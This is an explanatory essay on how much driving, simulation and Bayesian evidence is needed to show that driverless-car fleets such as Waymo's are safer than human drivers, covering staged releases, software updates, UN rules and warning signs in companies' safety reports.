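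After a death, a company might ask to continue testing until it reaches 351 million miles. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn that such extensions give a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Here, one extension would give a fleet exactly at the limit a 7.6% chance of passing, up from 5%. A sequential test avoids this by fixing in advance the mileage at which each number of deaths leads to a pass or a fail. At 99% confidence, though, a sequential test could pass a fleet with no deaths sooner than the ordinary test only if the tester accepted a more than 90% risk of failing a good system.

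The same rule works for failures per demand. The pressure vessel's protection may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, so showing that it meets this target takes 15,000 demands without a failure. Real overpressures occur once every two years, so 15,000 of them would take 30,000 years. A test rig that simulates one a minute needs about ten days, provided the simulated overpressures resemble the real ones.

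### What testing cannot reach

Engineers knew long before robotaxis were tested that verifying a very low failure rate by testing could take too long to be practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce one failure, which would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

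Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could shorten the test by extrapolating from how fast a program improves as they remove its bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They accept that testers can verify very strict targets for systems that receive few inputs and can run much faster than real time, which is why the test rig works for the pressure vessel. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't shorten its tests this way.

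Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no other information, a program that has run for a time *t₀* without failing will survive a further time *t* with probability:

*t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours before giving it even odds of completing another billion.

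Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that show up most often are found and repaired first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except by running the repaired program for a long time.

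When people fail often, these results are less of a problem for a target based on human performance. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. Driving falls between surgery and flight control. Assuming an average speed of 30 mph, the American road death rate is about 4 per 10 million hours of driving, roughly 4,000 times the rate in Butler and Finelli's example.

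### How far fleets have come

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. They concluded that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving alone could not demonstrate reliability before release.

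Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, cite RAND's figure that a self-driving fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the American road death rate of 2013. Showing a 20% improvement takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43, and a smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

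One company can now cover the distance in the American parity calculation in a year and a half. Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. By June 2026, its total for all cities was 271.3 million miles, about 220 million of them driven in the previous 18 months.

However, 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. If one of the roughly three crashes in Waymo's most serious category was fatal, about 435 million miles would be needed. The calculation also assumes the fleet is one unchanging driver on roads with the national death rate, while Waymo's miles come from many software versions on the streets of a few cities. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion still holds for new developers, who have no such fleet before release.

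Measuring safety takes far fewer miles for less severe outcomes than for deaths. Ten million miles is enough to tell whether software has halved injury crashes. In 2016 Paddock said that even this distance would not support statistical conclusions about safety, according to Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*. That is right for deaths, but not for injury crashes.

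### Simulating the dangerous moments

A simulator can skip the uneventful miles. Suppose dangerous cut-ins make up one in 10,000 encounters on the road, but the tester makes them half of 10,000 simulated encounters. If the car crashes in 50 of those 5,000 cut-ins, each crash counts for only 1/5,000 of a crash, because the simulator shows cut-ins 5,000 times too often:

50 × (1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 10,000 = 1 crash per million encounters

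On the road, the developer would expect only one crash in a million encounters. Importance sampling shortens the test by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weighting the results by how often they really occur. The tester therefore has to know those real frequencies. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as the tester believed, the true rate of crashes from them is three times the estimate. The simulator also has to reproduce what the car's sensors would see, and the estimate leaves out any hazard that nobody thought to simulate.

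Betschinske and colleagues reviewed this and other ways to reduce test driving, using automatic emergency braking as their example. They found that each had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads. Engineers can use simulation to find faults and compare versions cheaply, but they need road data to confirm the frequencies behind any claim about the overall rate.

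One method they consider well developed is to divide the risk into parts that are easier to measure. Suppose the target allows one injury per 100 million miles from a car braking for no reason, and one false stop in 1,000 injures somebody. The car may then make one false stop per 100,000 miles, and driving 300,000 miles without one would show that it meets this limit. Testing for injuries directly would take 300 million miles without an injury. The shorter test works only if the one-in-1,000 figure is right. If the real figure is one in 200, perhaps because this car brakes harder than the one that supplied the data, the car could pass and still injure five times as many people as the target allows.

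### From minor crashes to deaths

Developers also want to use injury crashes, which are common enough to count, to predict deaths. The simplest way is to assume that the software's crashes have the same mix of severities as human drivers' crashes. Koopman and Widen doubt that such predictions will be accurate, even with the more sophisticated method that Waymo has used. One reason is that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes, a common-cause failure that a record of minor crashes would not predict.

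Waymo's published figures allow a rough test of the simple version. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. Waymo had about 182 injury crashes by June 2026, so at the human ratio it would have had about ten serious ones. It had about three, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The prediction was in the right direction but overstated the number of serious crashes about threefold.

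With different software, the error could go the other way. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes and cause five deaths, while software has only 200 injury crashes. At the human ratio of deaths to crashes, the software would cause one death. But if its crashes happen mostly at high speed and are six times as likely to kill, it will cause six deaths, one more than the human drivers. A developer who relies on minor crashes to estimate deaths should therefore compare impact speeds and crash types as well as totals.

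Counts of how often a safety driver takes over are an even less direct measure of deaths. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in these counts useful for planning but unsuitable as the basis of a safety claim. Takeovers can become rarer because the software has improved or because the drivers have come to trust it.

### Starting from a stated belief

A developer knows more about a system than how far it has driven. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with test results by starting from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. But few people can justify a complete prior, and when the test produces no deaths, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior.

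Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of a prior to be specified, and uses the least favourable prior consistent with that part. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the developer aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and before any road testing is 90% confident of having achieved it. The least favourable prior then gives a 90% probability that the car only just meets this goal and a 10% probability that it is very slightly worse than human drivers, which is the kind of failure that takes longest to detect.

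The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car that meets its goal has a 99.3% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and one that is slightly worse than people has a 47.1% chance. Multiplying the starting odds by these chances gives:

(9 × 0.993) : (1 × 0.471) = 19 : 1

So 69 million miles without a death are enough, a quarter of RAND's figure. The table shows how strongly the required mileage depends on the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues give the 10% and 90% results, and the others follow from the same formula.

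| Belief, before road testing, that the car meets its goal | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it matches people |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row is absurd as a test, because it would let the developer claim parity without any driving. All the confidence would come from the prior, so a regulator should examine it at least as closely as the mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could rest on a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A good history of similar products can also support the prior, but confidence grows slowly. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a company's *n* previous products all met their goals, the next one will do so with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successful products with no failures, and no company has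 eight comparable driverless-car products.

Betschinske and colleagues add that there is no standard way to turn expert knowledge into a prior. Until there is one, they recommend a prior that favours no particular failure rate, which does not reduce the amount of test driving needed. That is the safer rule for approving a car, but the conservative method can still show a regulator exactly which belief a company is relying on and how much driving that belief replaces.

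If one person dies, the same formula raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the least favourable assumption is then that a car meeting its goal would be almost perfect, so even one death makes it much more likely that the car doesn't meet its goal.

### After an update or in a new city

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and receives new software every month. Each version covers about 8 million miles, over which human drivers would have about 31 injury crashes but only 0.1 deaths. The company can check whether each version has fewer injury crashes than human drivers would, but no version will be in use long enough to make the same check for deaths.

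Discarding the old evidence after every update would be wasteful, because most updates change only part of the system and many repair a known fault. But a repair may not work, as the violations recorded after Waymo's school-bus fix suggest. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even a small change to software can significantly alter its behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old record survives. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million death-free miles from the earlier example. The result depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

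| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the developer is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch. This is because the developer started with 90% confidence that the old version met its goal, and being no worse than the old version is a weaker claim. If the developer can justify the same 90% for the new version, it is better to start again. Even a 1% doubt adds 19 million miles, so "we only changed a few lines" is a poor argument without tests of what those lines affect.

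The same calculation applies to a move from one city to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a related method to a change of season. In its hypothetical example, 14% of winter situations are adverse but only 9% of summer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. A thousand failure-free winter situations then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds little. The paper keeps the software fixed and leaves updates to future work.

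The example goes from harder conditions to easier ones. A company that moves in the other direction, from sunny Phoenix to a snowy city, can't justify claiming that conditions are no worse. It can reuse evidence about things that haven't changed, such as how reliably the brakes respond, but it has to collect new evidence for snow.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release eases the problem of needing evidence from deployment to justify deployment, because a small fleet can gather the evidence for a larger one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) proposes basing the first release on validation, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and a sound safety culture. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the company ties each stage to a conservative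 prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period. The prediction improves as safe miles accumulate.

Here is a hypothetical plan for a robotaxi with a target of half the human crash rate. It uses Waymo's human baselines of 3.77 injury crashes and 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles.

| Exposure limit | Crashes human drivers would have | Expand at the limit with | Stop and investigate at |
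|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 4 with injuries | 7 or fewer | 8 |
| 10 million miles | 38 with injuries | 27 or fewer | 50 |
| 100 million miles | 21 with serious injuries | 13 or fewer | 30 |

If the count falls between the two thresholds, the fleet stays at its present size and the company must explain the result. The 1-million-mile stage is meant to catch very dangerous systems within few miles. A fleet five times as dangerous as human drivers would typically reach its eighth injury crash after about 420,000 miles. The stage cannot show that the cars are safer than human drivers, because a fleet that is no safer would pass it 96% of the time.

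The later stages can distinguish a safer fleet from one that only matches human drivers. A fleet that only matched them would pass each of these stages about 4% of the time, while one twice as safe would pass the 10-million-mile stage 97% of the time and the 100-million-mile stage 83% of the time. But human drivers would have caused only about one death over the whole distance, so approval for wider use would still depend partly on how severe the fleet's crashes were.

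The thresholds only work if the company fixes them, the baseline and the definition of a crash before it sees the data. It should also check the counts only when the plan says to, because if it checks every week, it will eventually see a favourable result by chance and could expand on the strength of it. An independent reviewer should classify the crashes and confirm the mileage, since a company that needs one fewer injury to expand has an incentive not to count a minor one, such as a sore neck.

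Dangerous faults should be a reason to stop, even before they cause a crash. If a car drives past a stopped school bus because of a fault that every car shares, the company should restrict the fleet at once, even if nobody was hurt. Each software update also needs its own staged rollout. Suppose a faulty update causes one crash per 10,000 miles in a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day. Installing it in every car would cause about 30 crashes on the first day, compared with one or two if it were installed in 5% of them.

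Written conditions for withdrawal also protect a good system from being withdrawn in a panic. Teoh and colleagues note that at both Uber and Cruise, a single notorious crash was enough to end the company's driverless programme. If a regulator has already said which events will pause a fleet and what the company must show to resume, it can respond to such a crash without improvising under public pressure.

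### What the UN rules add

The UN rules of June 2026 take a different approach. When the forum discussed the drafts in March, the Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote them explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the draft guidance of May, covers how authorities should confirm the manufacturer's tests, how to judge whether a simulation is credible, and which occurrences the manufacturer has to report after deployment. It also includes report templates and thresholds that define a critical occurrence.

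These duties provide much of what a staged release needs. Mandatory reporting could give authorities facts that American researchers have had to reconstruct from short crash descriptions. But the thresholds for reporting don't determine when a fleet should be stopped. The guidance explains the rules without adding obligations, and its list of topics includes no limits on exposure at each stage and no crash count that would trigger withdrawal. An authority that wants such limits has to agree on them with the manufacturer as part of the safety case, or set them through national rules on where and how many cars may operate.

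Mutual recognition creates a further gap. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to countries that accept another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. The accepting country may have different weather, road markings and driving habits, so deploying there is like deploying in a new city. Its officials may be the least prepared to judge how much of the old evidence still applies.

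ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when a vehicle's equipment works as designed. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it requires the manufacturer to keep checking, while its vehicles are in service, whether its estimate of the remaining risk at release was accurate. If a company predicted four injury crashes in the first 5 million miles and had 12, its safety case was probably wrong, even though human drivers would have had 19. The error matters because the company will use the same safety case to justify its next expansion.

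### Signs that a claim is failing

A safety claim can weaken for months before the crash rate clearly exceeds the target. Regulators and journalists can look for several warning signs in what a company publishes.

**Selective outcomes.** A company that used to report all injury crashes may begin to report only those in which an airbag deployed. If a fleet is no safer than human drivers and its owner tests ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" improvement by luck. A company can have a good reason to change its main outcome, but it should keep publishing the old one too.

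**Changing baselines.** Suppose a fleet's rate rises from 0.67 to 1.0 injury crashes per million miles while the company revises its human baseline from 3.77 to 5.6. The company can advertise an 82% reduction both times, although its cars now have about 50% more injury crashes per mile. A company that changes its baseline should report results for the same period under both the old and new versions. Official definitions also change. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so a fall in reported crashes after that month may be due to the new threshold rather than better driving.

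Crash counts without mileage don't show whether a fleet has become safer. If crashes fall by half, the fleet may have improved or may have driven half as far. A mileage total for the whole company is also too coarse. If monthly mileage is constant and a bad update doubles the crash rate in December, the annual rate rises by only 8%. Regulators need the mileage for each city and each software version.

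**Clusters of similar events.** Suppose a fleet with sound software would average half a crash a year of a certain type, such as hitting a stationary emergency vehicle. Three or more would then occur by chance in about 1.4% of years. But somebody who watches 20 such types has a 25% chance of seeing at least one cluster that large in a year when nothing is wrong. Investigators should therefore look at the logs before the statistics. If all three cars misread the same flashing lights, the fault is real even if chance could explain the number of crashes, and it is probably present in every other car in the fleet.
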